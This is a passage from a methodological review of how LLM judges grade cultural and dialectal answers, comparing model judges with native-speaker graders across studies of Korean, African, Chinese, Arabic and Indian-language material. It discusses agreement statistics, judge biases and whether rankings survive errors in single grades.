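| Custom too broad or too narrow (thick) | "Religious activities" treated as the same thing as Islamic study | 0.28–0.47 |
| Missing cultural context (thick) | A fan in a Seoul sports bar with a soda, where people usually drink beer with fried chicken | 0.19–0.31 |

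The low recall for missing context is partly a measurement problem, since an absent detail has no words to mark. A judge that noticed the missing beer might mark "sports bar" instead of "soda" and get no credit. But missing context also had the lowest recall (0.10 to 0.31) in a second task, where judges only had to say whether a sentence contained an error.

Smaller differences in the table are less reliable because Gemini 3.1 Pro sorted the errors into types, and its agreement with people on a sample was moderate (a kappa of 0.56, compared with 0.59 between people). The contrast was also smaller for the weaker judges. Averaged over 14 models, recall was only 3 to 10 percentage points lower for thick errors than for thin ones, depending on the country and language.

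The accuracies of up to 85% on the sentence task are less impressive than they look next to an F1 of 0.51. The published figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 both imply that only about 18% of the sentences contained an error, so a judge that called every sentence clean would have been about 82% accurate. Claude Opus 4.7 was 85% accurate but missed about three-quarters of the faulty sentences.

Judges did worst on American answers, with an average F1 of 0.21, and best on Bengali ones, with 0.42. The American answers contained few language mistakes, and 70% of the errors that people found in them were thick, while the Bengali answers had many plain errors in language. The gap in scores therefore does not mean that judges know Bangladesh better than the United States. In Korea and Indonesia, where answers in two languages can be compared within the same country, judges found a larger share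 of the errors in English answers than in Korean or Indonesian ones.

### True statements that sound wrong

Before testing the judges, the researchers tried two older ways of checking cultural content. In one, a judge checks whether an answer is consistent with a documented norm. For a question about Korean desserts, the norm was that garlic bread in South Korea is often sweet. An answer said that modern Korean bakeries sometimes use black garlic in chocolate truffles or ice cream. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, accepted it as consistent with the norm, but the Korean annotators rejected it because they knew of no such desserts.

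The norm concerns sweet garlic bread and contains too little about truffles to settle the matter. The same problem occurred throughout the 210 answers that had a documented norm. The 98 that passed still averaged 6.1 marked errors each, compared with 8.6 for those that failed.

The two annotators' objection to black garlic could be wrong even though they agree, because one bakery in a garlic-growing town would make the sentence literally true. They might still find the sentence odd as a description of Korean desserts in general, and the older methods leave out that sort of judgement.

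The other method breaks an answer into factual claims and looks each one up. Its F1 was 0.20 with Wikipedia and 0.12 with Google Search. Fact checks cannot catch errors in grammar or tone, which explains part of the low scores. But precision was also poor, at 0.17 and 0.20, and picking sentences at random might have done about as well, since 18% of them contained an error. Wikipedia did not support 73% of the claims, mostly because it has too little about everyday life in these countries.

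A search can also mislead when it supports a claim. In a passage about funerals, one answer described *han* as a Korean concept of collective grief and sorrow. The search confirmed that the concept exists and has roughly that meaning. But the answer presented *han* as grief for the dead, while Koreans use it for a much broader historical feeling. In 2,122 sentences, annotators found an error in the wording around a claim that the search had supported.

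### How much would one local reader find?

*JuICE* concludes that judges consistently miss thick errors that local residents readily identify. However, it does not report a score for people doing the same task, which is needed to test this claim.

Its annotation statistics allow a rough estimate. One reader marked an average of 2.26 errors per answer, and the other reader confirmed about 76% of them, which leaves 1.7. The final list has 7.1 errors per answer. A single local reader therefore noticed about 24% of the listed errors at first, while Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55%. On the same scale as the judges, the reader's F1 would be about 0.37. (If the published 2.26 counts both readers' marks together, which the other figures make unlikely, one reader's share is even smaller.)

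This comparison is unfair to the people because, by the same arithmetic, more than half the errors on the list were found only by Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 or both. Newer models from the same two companies took the top three places, and they may look for the same kinds of errors as those two models.

To address this, the researchers rescored the judges on only the errors that people had found. The highest recall was 0.48, from Gemini 3 Flash, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.46. The highest F1 was only 0.26, but F1 is misleading here because the list leaves out errors that only models had found. If a judge reports one of those errors, it counts as a false alarm, even though two people had confirmed it. Recall doesn't have this problem, and by that measure every judge missed more than half of the errors that local readers had marked.

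There is still no figure for how often the second reader independently marked the same errors as the first. A judge that finds 48% of the errors is doing rather well if two Korean readers overlap on only a third of their marks, but badly if they overlap on 80%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's measured precision of 0.46 is likely too low. More than half of its marks matched nothing on the full list of errors, but many of those marks were probably real errors that nobody had listed. When people checked marks from its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, they confirmed about 90% of them.

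People may also agree too easily when a model gives them a fluent explanation of what is wrong. In all seven combinations of country and language, they confirmed the models' marks more often (84% to 93%) than each other's (64% to 87%). The researchers could have tested this by planting a few marks with invented explanations, but they do not describe doing so.

Thick errors made up 46.5% of the errors people found, compared with 39.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 24.0% for GPT-5.1. But Gemini marked far more errors in total, and applying these shares to the confirmed marks gives about 1.7 thick errors per answer for Gemini and 0.8 for one reader. The evidence therefore shows that judges are worse at finding thick errors than thin ones and miss many that local people see, but it does not show that a judge finds fewer thick errors than one local reader would.

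The readers were a narrow group. The researchers recruited them mainly through universities and Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Eight of the ten Koreans were under 25, and 13 of the 14 Bangladeshis were men. Older people might have noticed other faults in an answer about family holidays. The researchers also required everyone to agree, which removed errors that only some local people recognise. Qadri and colleagues treat such disagreement as something an evaluation should record.

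### Checking against a rubric

Vo and Koyejo (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *CURE*, calling their judge "a reliable proxy for human evaluation". Ten models answered questions about behaviour in particular cultures and explained their reasoning. GPT-5 graded the explanations on whether they covered the relevant norm, respected differences between subgroups, showed an understanding of a symbol's meaning, and connected the person, the situation and the norm.

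Three trained annotators graded 400 of the answers with the same rubrics. GPT-5's agreement with them on whether an answer was correct had a kappa of 0.79, close to the 0.82 among the annotators. Its ratings of the four qualities had correlations with theirs of 0.72 to 0.81. Seventy-eight answers had large disagreements, most often over fine distinctions between subgroups. Vo and Koyejo then adjusted the grading, which raised the correlation for coherence from 0.75 to 0.81, but they do not report testing the adjusted version on new answers.

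These results are compatible with the weaker ones above because the judge had a much easier task. To grade coverage, for example, GPT-5 received the correct norm and had to decide whether the model's explanation clearly matched or paraphrased it. Neither GPT-5 nor the annotators needed to know the norm beforehand, and the annotators could hardly have grown up in all the countries concerned (one of the four datasets covers 145). The kappa of 0.79 is good evidence that GPT-5 can compare an explanation with a written norm about as well as a trained person can, but it doesn't measure whether GPT-5 would have noticed the error about the Bangladeshi coffee shop.

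An F1 of 0.51 and a kappa of 0.79 are also on different scales. Gemini 3.1 Pro's published results on the sentence task correspond to a kappa of about 0.48, which is fairer to compare with 0.79, although the judges and answers differ.

If somebody from Dhaka writes a criterion that the friends in the story should meet at a tea stall, not a coffee shop, the judge has only that detail to check, and the criterion and the answer contain all the information it needs. Without the criterion, it has to read an answer of about 32 sentences, perhaps six of which contain an error, and decide for each detail whether a local reader would have expected something else. The first task is easier, but the judge looks only for what the writer of the rubric foresaw. The 98 answers that passed the norm check would have received full marks under a rubric containing only that norm, despite their six errors each.

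In *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect*, Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez (2026) used a newer judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, in both ways on the same translations. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 translated the subtitles of five Soviet comedies into English under six sets of instructions. The films contain 71 lines that Russian speakers still quote in everyday conversation. A native Russian speaker who had worked as a translator scored the translations of those lines without knowing which instructions had produced them.

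When Sonnet read whole translations and looked for faults itself, its ranking of the six sets of translation instructions correlated with the human ranking at an average of −0.21 for GPT-6 Sol's translations and −0.32 for Opus's. When it received only the famous lines, each with an approved translation and a note on what made the line work, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.73. One set of instructions had told the translators to copy the approved translations, which made part of the ranking easy. Without that set, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.52.

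The contrast exaggerates the effect of searching unprompted, because the human scored only the famous lines while the whole-text judge also counted faults in hundreds of ordinary ones. The experiment also cannot show how much of the benefit came from knowing where to look and how much from the note or the approved translation. But divided attention does not fully explain the whole-text judge's trouble. An older judge, GPT-5.4, made 1,928 complaints about GPT-5.2's translations of the films, and only 14% concerned a famous line. Another model compared those complaints with the approved notes and judged that just 11% identified the real difficulty.

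Newer models are better at finding such lines, at least with help from the web. When translating, GPT-5.2 found 29 of the 71 and Opus 5.5 found 58, though by Sonnet's grading Opus explained only 47 of those correctly. These lines are famous quotations that fans discuss online, so they are easier to look up than the right place for a Bangladeshi character to drink tea.

Explaining the point of a line to the judge did not always help. In *Carnival Night*, a drunken lecturer counts up through the stars and declares that five are best, alluding to how Soviet cognac was graded. Sonnet seldom marked down translations that lost the allusion, even when its prompt included the approved note explaining the line.

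## Which people should a judge agree with?

Testing a judge against people means treating some group's grades as correct, and the choice of group can change the result. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which compared 54 judges with three expert graders per answer, acknowledges that its human grades may reflect North American perspectives. A judge that matched those graders perfectly could still misjudge an answer about a clinic in Kenya.

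### Stories for five African communities

In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) had seven language models write 199 stories about everyday life with diabetes. Each story has four short paragraphs, each with a picture. The stories are set among the Hausa of northern Nigeria, the Kikuyu and Luo of Kenya, the AmaXhosa of South Africa and the Xichangana community in Mozambique. The Xichangana stories are in Portuguese and the rest in English.

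Nineteen people from these communities each scored about 40 stories about their own community from 0 to 100 for cultural fit. They had first practised on 20 other stories and discussed their disagreements. Kikuyu, Luo and AmaXhosa graders all objected to *sadza*, a Zimbabwean food, in stories about their own people. Another story described *umxhentso*, an AmaXhosa dance, as something to eat.

Kimi-K2.6, Gemma-4-31B, GPT-5.5, Qwen-3.5-122B and Qwen-3.5-9B scored the same stories on the same scale. The researchers averaged three runs of each judge. In the table, human agreement is the intraclass correlation for a single grader, and the last two columns give the range over the five judges:

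| Community | Graders | Human agreement | People's average score | Judges' correlation with people | Judges' average minus people's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 3 | 0.81 | 57.4 | 0.67 to 0.80 | +1 to +7 |
| Luo | 6 | 0.63 | 65.6 | 0.82 to 0.89 | −6 to +6 |
| AmaXhosa | 2 | 0.63 | 62.8 | 0.26 to 0.40 | −1 to +15 |
| Kikuyu | 4 | 0.60 | 76.2 | 0.50 to 0.64 | −16 to −2 |
| Xichangana | 4 | 0.33 | 24.5 | 0.39 to 0.51 | +36 to +45 |

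Agreement among human graders does not explain how well the judges did. The Luo graders agreed with each other as much as the AmaXhosa graders did, yet GPT-5.5's correlation with the graders was 0.88 for Luo and 0.28 for AmaXhosa.

The Xichangana graders had the lowest agreement, an intraclass correlation of 0.33, because the stories they graded hardly differed. This measure compares the differences between graders with the differences between stories, and the scores had a standard deviation of only 4.5 points. Together, the two figures imply that a single grader was typically within about 4 to 6 points of the group's shared view. The graders disagreed about which bad stories were slightly less bad, while the judges gave the average story a score in the 60s.

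The language of the stories may partly explain the high scores. One Xichangana grader noticed that the stories often used the gerund, which is typical of Brazilian Portuguese. A judge that rewards fluent Portuguese could easily miss this, though Ochieng and colleagues did not test whether it caused the high scores.

### Consistent marks can still be wrong

The graders also highlighted the passages that made a story feel connected to their community and gave each passage a category, such as food or forms of address. A judge, which the paper does not identify, did the same task three times with identical settings. For the Hausa stories, the judge's marks matched between two runs with an F1 of 0.82, while two Hausa graders matched each other with an F1 of 0.47. The combined marks of several judges matched the human graders' marks with a strict F1 of 0.08.

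The strict score exaggerates the gap because it requires exactly the same words and the same category. Judges tended to mark longer passages than people did, with a median length of eight words or word pieces compared with three. A looser rule, requiring the same category and more than half the words of the shorter passage, raises the Hausa F1 to 0.20. That is still well below the human figure of 0.47, although the paper does not report how much overlap that figure required.

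Repeating a judge only reveals how much its marks vary at random. If a judge's marks are too high by b points on average and vary between runs with variance v, the average of n runs has an expected squared error of

b² + v/n.

More runs reduce the error from variation between runs but not the error from a judge's consistent bias. If a judge scores Xichangana stories 36 points too high and its scores vary by 6 points between runs (the 6 is an invented figure), the typical error falls only from 36.5 points with one run to 36.2 with three. Agreement between different judges doesn't prove they are correct either, since all five scored the Xichangana stories too high by similar amounts.

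### American and Chinese graders

Many Americans associate convenience-store food with low quality, but in mainland China convenience stores are a normal source of fresh meals. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces VOIR DIRE, a test built from cases like this. It has 626 AI-generated images of food, fashion and architecture, half American and half Chinese. Each image comes with a question about taste or custom, answered on a scale from 1 to 5. Five graders from the United States and five from mainland China rated every image.

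The graders agreed well within each group, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese. The correlation between the groups was −0.12. Both groups recognised which culture an image came from, so they disagreed about its merits rather than its content. The researchers chose questions that the two cultures might answer differently, so the −0.12 doesn't measure how far Americans and Chinese differ in general.

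Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Llama 4 Scout, GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-VL-Flash then rated the images. Their average error, in points, depended on which group was the standard:

| Images | Judges and US graders | Judges and Chinese graders | US and Chinese graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 | 2.16 |

Overall, the judges' scores were closer to those of the Chinese graders, even though three of the six judges come from American companies. Lee and colleagues attribute much of this to the judges' generous scoring. Only 6% to 16% of the judges' ratings were a 1 or a 2, so their scores tended to be closer to those of whichever group liked the image more.

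The published averages support this explanation. The US graders rated American images 2.20 points above Chinese ones, and the Chinese graders rated Chinese images 0.85 points above American ones. The amounts by which each group rated its own culture's images higher than the other group did must therefore add up to 3.05 points. Neither amount can exceed the average difference in the table's last column, so the Americans rated American images 0.9 to 1.4 points higher than the Chinese did, and the Chinese rated Chinese images 1.7 to 2.2 points higher than the Americans did. A judge that gave nearly everything a 4 would tend to be closer to the Americans on American images and to the Chinese on Chinese ones. It would also be closer to the Chinese graders overall, because the two groups differ more on Chinese images.

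Telling the judges to answer as a typical American helped only a little. On the 213 images that US graders rated 2 or lower, the judges gave marks that low 10% to 24% of the time, and 22% to 27% with the most effective American persona. On Chinese images, only Llama 4 Scout ended up closer to the US graders than to the Chinese graders. Switching the prompt between English and Chinese made almost no difference. The country of the judge's developer shifted the balance between the two groups of graders by about 0.1 points. Showing the judges five rated examples, one for each mark, led them to give more 5s but no more 1s or 2s.

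Lee and colleagues conclude that the judges are not only too generous but also default to one culture's norms, because the lean persisted when the judges were given an American persona. This conclusion seems less secure, since the persona removed only a small part of the generosity and the rest could account for the remaining lean. Testing the judges on images for which the American graders were usually the more generous group would separate the two explanations.

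The graders were also few and young (24 to 30), and they rated images, which is a different task from grading a paragraph in dialect. But the study's main recommendation, to report a judge's agreement with each group separately, doesn't depend on the task being the same. A single pooled figure would have hidden the split between the groups.

### Graders who do not speak the dialect

People sometimes disagree because they don't understand the text. Arabic datasets often mix several dialects and assign sentences to Arabic speakers at random, so a Moroccan may have to label a sentence in Iraqi Arabic. In *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets*, Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater (2024) examined 15 sets of labels made this way. They used a program to score how dialectal each sentence was, and calculated how often everyone who labeled a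 sentence agreed.

In 8 of the 12 sets on topics such as sentiment, sarcasm and offensive language, graders agreed clearly less as the text became more dialectal. In three more sets, where graders had to name the dialect, they agreed more easily on strongly dialectal text because it contains more clues to the dialect. Keleg and colleagues recommend sending strongly dialectal sentences to native speakers of that dialect and letting any Arabic speaker label the rest.

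The dialects most of the graders spoke were unknown, so the study can't prove that unfamiliarity caused the disagreement. People also use dialect in private life and in jokes, and such text may be harder for anyone to label. Agreement can be misleading too, because graders who don't understand most of a sentence can still agree on a label if they all recognise one insult in it.

*The Effect of Arabic Dialect Familiarity on Data Annotation* (Abu Farha and Magdy, 2022) used a better standard, because the people who wrote its 1,400 sentences had stated each sentence's dialect and whether they meant it sarcastically. Twenty-two Arabic speakers labelled the sentences. The Egyptian speakers labelled more than half of the sentences in every other variety as Egyptian, including 58% of those in Levantine (the Arabic of Syria, Lebanon and their neighbours).

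The paper concludes that graders also detect sarcasm better in their own dialect, but its figures are mixed. Egyptian speakers had an F1 of 0.60 on Egyptian sarcasm and 0.27 on Gulf sarcasm. That comparison isn't fair, because a quarter of the Egyptian sentences were sarcastic and only 6% of the Gulf ones, and F1 is harder to raise when there is little to find. Comparing different graders on the same dialect avoids this:

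| Graders' own dialect | Egyptian text | Levantine text | Gulf text | North African text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Levantine | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Gulf (one person) | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| North African | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.74 |

Native speakers were not the best graders of Egyptian, Levantine or Gulf text, and on North African text they only tied with Levantine speakers. Egyptian television and film have made Egyptian Arabic familiar across the region, which may explain the Egyptian result. The evidence that graders make more errors on unfamiliar dialects is therefore fairly good for identifying a dialect but uneven for understanding it. A test of whether a judge can recognise Levantine would be badly inaccurate if most of the graders were Egyptian, because they would mark some of the judge's correct answers as wrong.

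### Averaging, keeping the spread, or deferring to the community

Most evaluations average the human marks or take a majority vote. Both methods assume that each answer has one right mark, which graders sometimes miss. If five graders are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 also estimates how often each grader is wrong and gives reliable graders more weight. Averaging works well for questions such as whether a university offers a particular degree.

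A majority vote makes an error more likely when most graders tend to make the same mistake. If five Egyptian speakers each independently had a 58% chance of labelling a Levantine sentence as Egyptian, the majority would do so about 65% of the time. Averaging also hides real differences in taste. If the American graders give an image a 2 and the Chinese graders give it a 4, the average is a 3, a score neither group gave.

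The second approach keeps the whole spread of marks as the target. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) contrasts this goal with recovering one true label. For a pass/fail question, a good judge should estimate p, the share of people who would pass the answer. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) points out that matching the amount of disagreement is not enough. If 20% of people would pass an answer and the judge predicts 80%, the variance p(1 − p) is 0.16 either way, but the judge wrongly predicts that most people would pass it.

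Carelessness probably doesn't explain all of the spread. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports that graders differ in how often they use each label, which suggests lasting personal habits. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) adds that graders may disagree because they consider two marks reasonable but have to choose one. Suppose ten people all think a joke in dialect could fairly pass or fail, and eight happen to choose "fail". A majority vote would count a judge's "pass" as an error, although all ten would accept it.

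Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting graders select every mark they find reasonable. They compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The judge chosen with the usual method performed 34% worse than the one chosen with a method that allowed for several reasonable marks. Grading dialect is a different task, but the same problem arises wherever a rubric requires graders to decide whether something sounds natural.

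A grader's mistake and a minority opinion look the same in the data. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) notes that most research assumes either that all variation is noise or that all of it is real. Estimating how opinion is divided also takes many graders, and few dialect studies have more than three. The standard error of an estimated proportion p with n graders is √(p(1 − p)/n), so when opinion is evenly divided, the error is 0.29 with three graders and 0.10 with 25.

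A third view is that a judge should agree with members of the community concerned. Bergman and Diab (2022) argue in *Towards Responsible Natural Language Annotation for the Varieties of Arabic* that people with cultural and linguistic expertise should be included when labelling Arabic. In their study, graders were more lenient about possible hate speech in their native dialect, perhaps because they could tell rough language from hatred.

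Local graders can also accept correct answers that are missing from the reference. In *CulturalRiddles*, Nguyen, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected riddles from 62 communities and had native speakers grade models' answers. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash graded the same answers with the same references. Each judge agreed with the native speakers about as well as two native speakers agreed with each other (kappas of 0.79 to 0.81, against 0.80). But the judges rejected 25% to 29% of the answers that native speakers had accepted as valid alternatives to the reference, such as another name for the same game, compared with about 5% of those marked simply as correct. A judge can therefore match the human kappa and still have a particular weakness in local knowledge.

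The difficulty with this view is deciding who speaks for a community. In the African study, two women aged 25 to 29 represented the AmaXhosa, and no grader in any community was over 44. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites a warning that demographic groups do not fully explain differences between individuals. Groups of graders can also differ in strictness, as the Iraqi and Egyptian graders in Abdoli and colleagues' study did, and the stricter group does not necessarily know its culture better.

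These three views can be combined. Deferring to the community settles who should grade, while averaging and keeping the spread are ways to handle the marks. A reasonable approach is to recruit graders who know the dialect or custom, average their marks on matters of fact, and keep the spread on matters of tone and fit. If the answer is meant for several communities, each community needs its own result.

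### What low human agreement excuses

When graders disagree, even a perfect judge can't match their average exactly. How closely it could match depends on the reliability of that average. With k graders and an intraclass correlation of I for a single grader,

reliability R = kI / (1 + (k − 1)I),

highest expected correlation = √R.

For the AmaXhosa stories, k = 2 and I = 0.63, so R is 0.77 and a judge that captured the graders' shared view perfectly would have a correlation of about 0.88 with their average. The best judge, Qwen-3.5-9B, reached 0.40. With only 40 stories, its true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.63, but even 0.63 is well below 0.88. Disagreement between the two graders therefore can't fully explain the judges' low correlations, although the sample is too small to show exactly how poor the judges were. For Luo, the limit is about 0.95, and Kimi-K2.6 reached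 0.89.

A test with much lower human agreement could not reliably distinguish a good judge from a much weaker one. Suppose two people grade 40 answers with an intraclass correlation of 0.1. The expected correlation with their average grade is only 0.43 for a perfect judge and 0.21 for a judge that captures their shared view half as well. With so few answers, chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. A low score in such a test is therefore almost no evidence that the judge is poor, and the only remedy is more graders, more answers or clearer instructions.

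Low agreement does excuse a judge when people disagree for good reasons and some of them would defend the judge's mark. VOIR DIRE is the clearest example, since each group was consistent and no judge could match both. Even then, the excuse covers only the disputed answers. The Xichangana graders disagreed on small differences but all thought the stories were a poor fit, so a judge that gave the stories 60 or more contradicted all of them.

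*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models disagree with people mostly on texts that also divide people, and concluded that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in the text or the instructions. But graders who don't speak a dialect may disagree about strongly dialectal text because they can't understand it, and a model judge may fail on the same text for the same reason. Having native speakers regrade those texts would show which explanation is right.

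On the riddles, where the graders do know the language, ambiguity can account for only some of the disagreement between judges. When the two judges disagreed on whether an answer was correct, two native speakers also disagreed 27% of the time, compared with about 3% when the judges agreed. Disagreement between judges is a useful sign that an answer is hard to grade. But in the other 73% of the cases where the judges disagreed, the native speakers agreed with each other, so one of the judges had misgraded the answer.

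## Can a judge that misgrades single answers still rank models correctly?

A judge can be useful without grading every answer correctly. Developers mostly want to know which of several models is best, and they average hundreds or thousands of grades into a leaderboard that ranks the models. Errors in single grades may largely cancel out in the averages. If they do, a judge could rank models correctly on dialect and cultural questions even if it often misgrades individual answers, and developers would need far fewer native speakers.

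Research on other kinds of text gives some support to the idea that a judge can misgrade single answers and still rank models correctly. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a comparison of 48 judge set-ups, which found that the quality of a judge's single verdicts can diverge from that of its ranking. It also cites a study of text ranking in which most disagreements were over pairs of nearly equal quality, where a mistake has little effect on the overall order.

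### Which errors average out

Whether the argument works depends on the kind of error. A judge's mark for one answer has four parts:

mark = true quality + general bias + model-specific bias + random error.

True quality is the score that suitable native speakers would agree on. The general bias is how much too high or too low the judge scores all models. The model-specific bias is any further amount it adds to or subtracts from the scores of one model's answers. The random error varies from answer to answer and averages zero.

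Over n answers, the judge's average for model m is

Jₘ = Qₘ + b + sₘ + ēₘ,

where Qₘ is the model's average true quality, b is the general bias, sₘ is the model-specific bias and ēₘ is the average random error. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, the typical size of ēₘ is σ/√n, so a hundred times as many answers make it ten times smaller. The gap between models D and S is

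J_D − J_S = (Q_D − Q_S) + (s_D − s_S) + (ē_D − ē_S).

The general bias cancels out when models are compared. Leniency, the judges' most common fault in the studies of proverbs and customs, therefore doesn't affect a ranking unless it pushes so many marks to the top of the scale that the differences between models disappear. But the difference in model-specific bias remains, and grading more answers does not reduce it.

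Suppose two models answer questions from Egyptians who want replies in Egyptian Arabic. Model D writes Egyptian, and Model S writes Modern Standard Arabic. The judge gives every answer one point too many out of ten, but takes 0.8 off for dialect:

| | Model D (dialect) | Model S (standard) |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| General bias | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Model-specific bias | −0.8 | 0 |
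| Judge's long-run average | 7.2 | 7.5 |

The judge puts the worse model first. If its random errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points, the chance that it ranks the models correctly is:

| Answers per model | Without the dialect penalty | With the dialect penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 46% |
| 25 | 81% | 30% |
| 400 | over 99.9% | 2% |

As the judge grades more answers, its ranking becomes almost certain to be right without the penalty and almost certain to be wrong with it. A developer who saw a clear gap over 400 answers would have no reason to doubt the wrong ranking.

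The penalty differs between the models only because one writes in dialect and the other doesn't. If both wrote in Egyptian Arabic to the same extent, both would lose 0.8 points and their order would stay the same. A judge with a known bias, such as the reward models that gave lower scores to African American English generated by rules, may therefore still be safe for comparing models that write similarly.

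*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found severe position bias even in two very consistent judges. This bias is also harmless to a ranking if each model's answers appear first equally often.

*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) reports a test of search systems in which LLM judges ranked every system built on a language model above certain comparison systems, while human judges ranked them in the opposite order.

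### Thirty models in ten Indian languages

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence in favour of judges. The study tested 30 models in ten Indian languages, with 12 to 20 per language. Native speakers wrote 20 questions for each language: five on health, five on finance and ten on culture, such as why a bride's parents pay for the birth of her first child in Telugu tradition. Three native speakers graded each answer and each pair of answers. They worked for Karya, an Indian company that pays people in rural and poor communities for data work. GPT-4 graded the same answers and pairs.

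Agreement on single grades (Fleiss' kappa) was:

| Questions | Pairwise: GPT-4 and people | Pairwise: among people | Direct: GPT-4 and people | Direct: among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Cultural | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Health and finance | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.49 |

GPT-4 was nearly as good as another person at choosing between two answers, but clearly worse at marking one answer alone, especially on culture.

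The rankings agreed much better. Watts and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs).

Tau averaged 0.76 for the pairwise leaderboards and 0.65 for direct scoring. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, so GPT-4 and the native speakers agreed on the order of about 88% of pairs of models with pairwise comparison and 82% with direct scoring. In Marathi, GPT-4's single verdicts agreed unusually poorly with people's, yet its pairwise leaderboard had a tau of 0.82, one of the highest. Most of its errors there must have cancelled, as expected from the argument for judges.

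The agreement is less impressive at the top of the table. Bengali had the lowest pairwise tau, 0.66, and these were its five leading models:

| Model | People's rank | GPT-4's rank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 3 |
| Llama-3 70B | 2 | 5 |
| Gemini-Pro 1.0 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 4 |
| SamwaadLLM | 5 | 1 |

The judge picked the same top five of the 15 models, but it reversed seven of the ten pairs among them. The tau of 0.66 for the whole table came mostly from separating these five from the weaker models, such as Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B.

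Nor were all the reversals near-ties. The leaderboards use Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side wins:

expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)).

People rated GPT-4o 304 points above SamwaadLLM, which corresponds to GPT-4o winning about 85% of the time. GPT-4, as the judge, rated SamwaadLLM 84 points higher. There were only 20 questions per language, so a different set might have changed both rankings, but random errors in the judge's grades alone are unlikely to explain a disagreement this large.

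The study also found direct evidence of model-specific biases. GPT-4 ranked itself an average of 1.4 places higher than people ranked it, the largest gain among the 11 models that appeared in most of the languages. It also tended to favour Gemma 7B, another company's model. When people had found invented content in both answers, GPT-4 still chose a winner 87% of the time, while people did so 53% of the time. Watts and colleagues noticed that confidently stated inventions could mislead GPT-4, which would help any model that produces them.

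GPT-4 is now a very old judge model. The leaderboards also mix cultural questions with questions on health and finance, and the study reports no separate ranking for culture, where grading of single answers was worst.

### The GPT-5 paradox

In *Samiksha*, Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, later ran a much larger test with newer models. They collected more than 23,000 questions about health, law, education and finance in 11 languages of India, including Indian English. Native speakers based the questions on everyday concerns, after 14 civil society organisations helped choose the topics. The project gathered about 150,000 human assessments and 1.6 million from four judges: Qwen3-235B-Instruct, Sarvam-M, Kimi-K2-Instruct and Gemma-3-27B-Instruct.

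Tau between the human and judge rankings of the 14 models that people graded was only 0.27. That means roughly 58 of the 91 pairs of models were in the same order in both rankings, compared with about 45 expected by chance. Two unrelated rankings of 14 models would agree at least that well about one time in ten.

GPT-5 accounts for the most striking disagreement, which Bhat and colleagues call the "GPT-5 paradox". When people marked single answers from 1 to 3, GPT-5 came last. The judges put it first. Here it is beside Qwen3-235B-Instruct, the model people marked highest:

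| | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People's average | 2.68 | 2.43 |
| Judges' average | 2.77 | 2.78 |
| Judges minus people | +0.09 | +0.35 |

The judges' bias differed between the two models by 0.26 points, just more than the 0.25-point difference in quality, so the judges reversed their order. These figures are approximate because the judges graded more questions than the people did. A check for general leniency would have missed the problem because the judges' overall average, about 2.51, was close to the people's, 2.57, though the judges' average includes three weaker models that people didn't grade.

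No judge came from OpenAI, GPT-5's developer, so judges favoring their own text can't explain the result. All four judges rated GPT-5 highly, and averaging their scores would not have removed a shared bias. Bhat and colleagues describe GPT-5's answers as seemingly complete but wordy, full of jargon and poorly adapted to India. When given examples of people's grades, the judge Sarvam-M ranked GPT-5 sixth instead of first, which suggests that at least part of the bias depended on how the judge interpreted the task.

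But it isn't clear that the judges were wrong about GPT-5. When people compared two answers side by side, GPT-5 came second overall, behind Gemma-3-27B-Instruct, and first in Kannada and Telugu. For GPT-5, these comparisons differ from people's marks for single answers almost as much as the judges' results do. The scoring rule may be partly responsible. An answer got separate marks for content and language, each 3 for no faults, 2 for one and 1 for two or more, so a long, detailed answer could lose marks for several faults and still beat a thinner one in a direct comparison. Bhat and colleagues don't test this explanation. Until someone does, the paradox is good evidence that a ranking depends on the grading task, but weaker evidence that judges overrate GPT-5.

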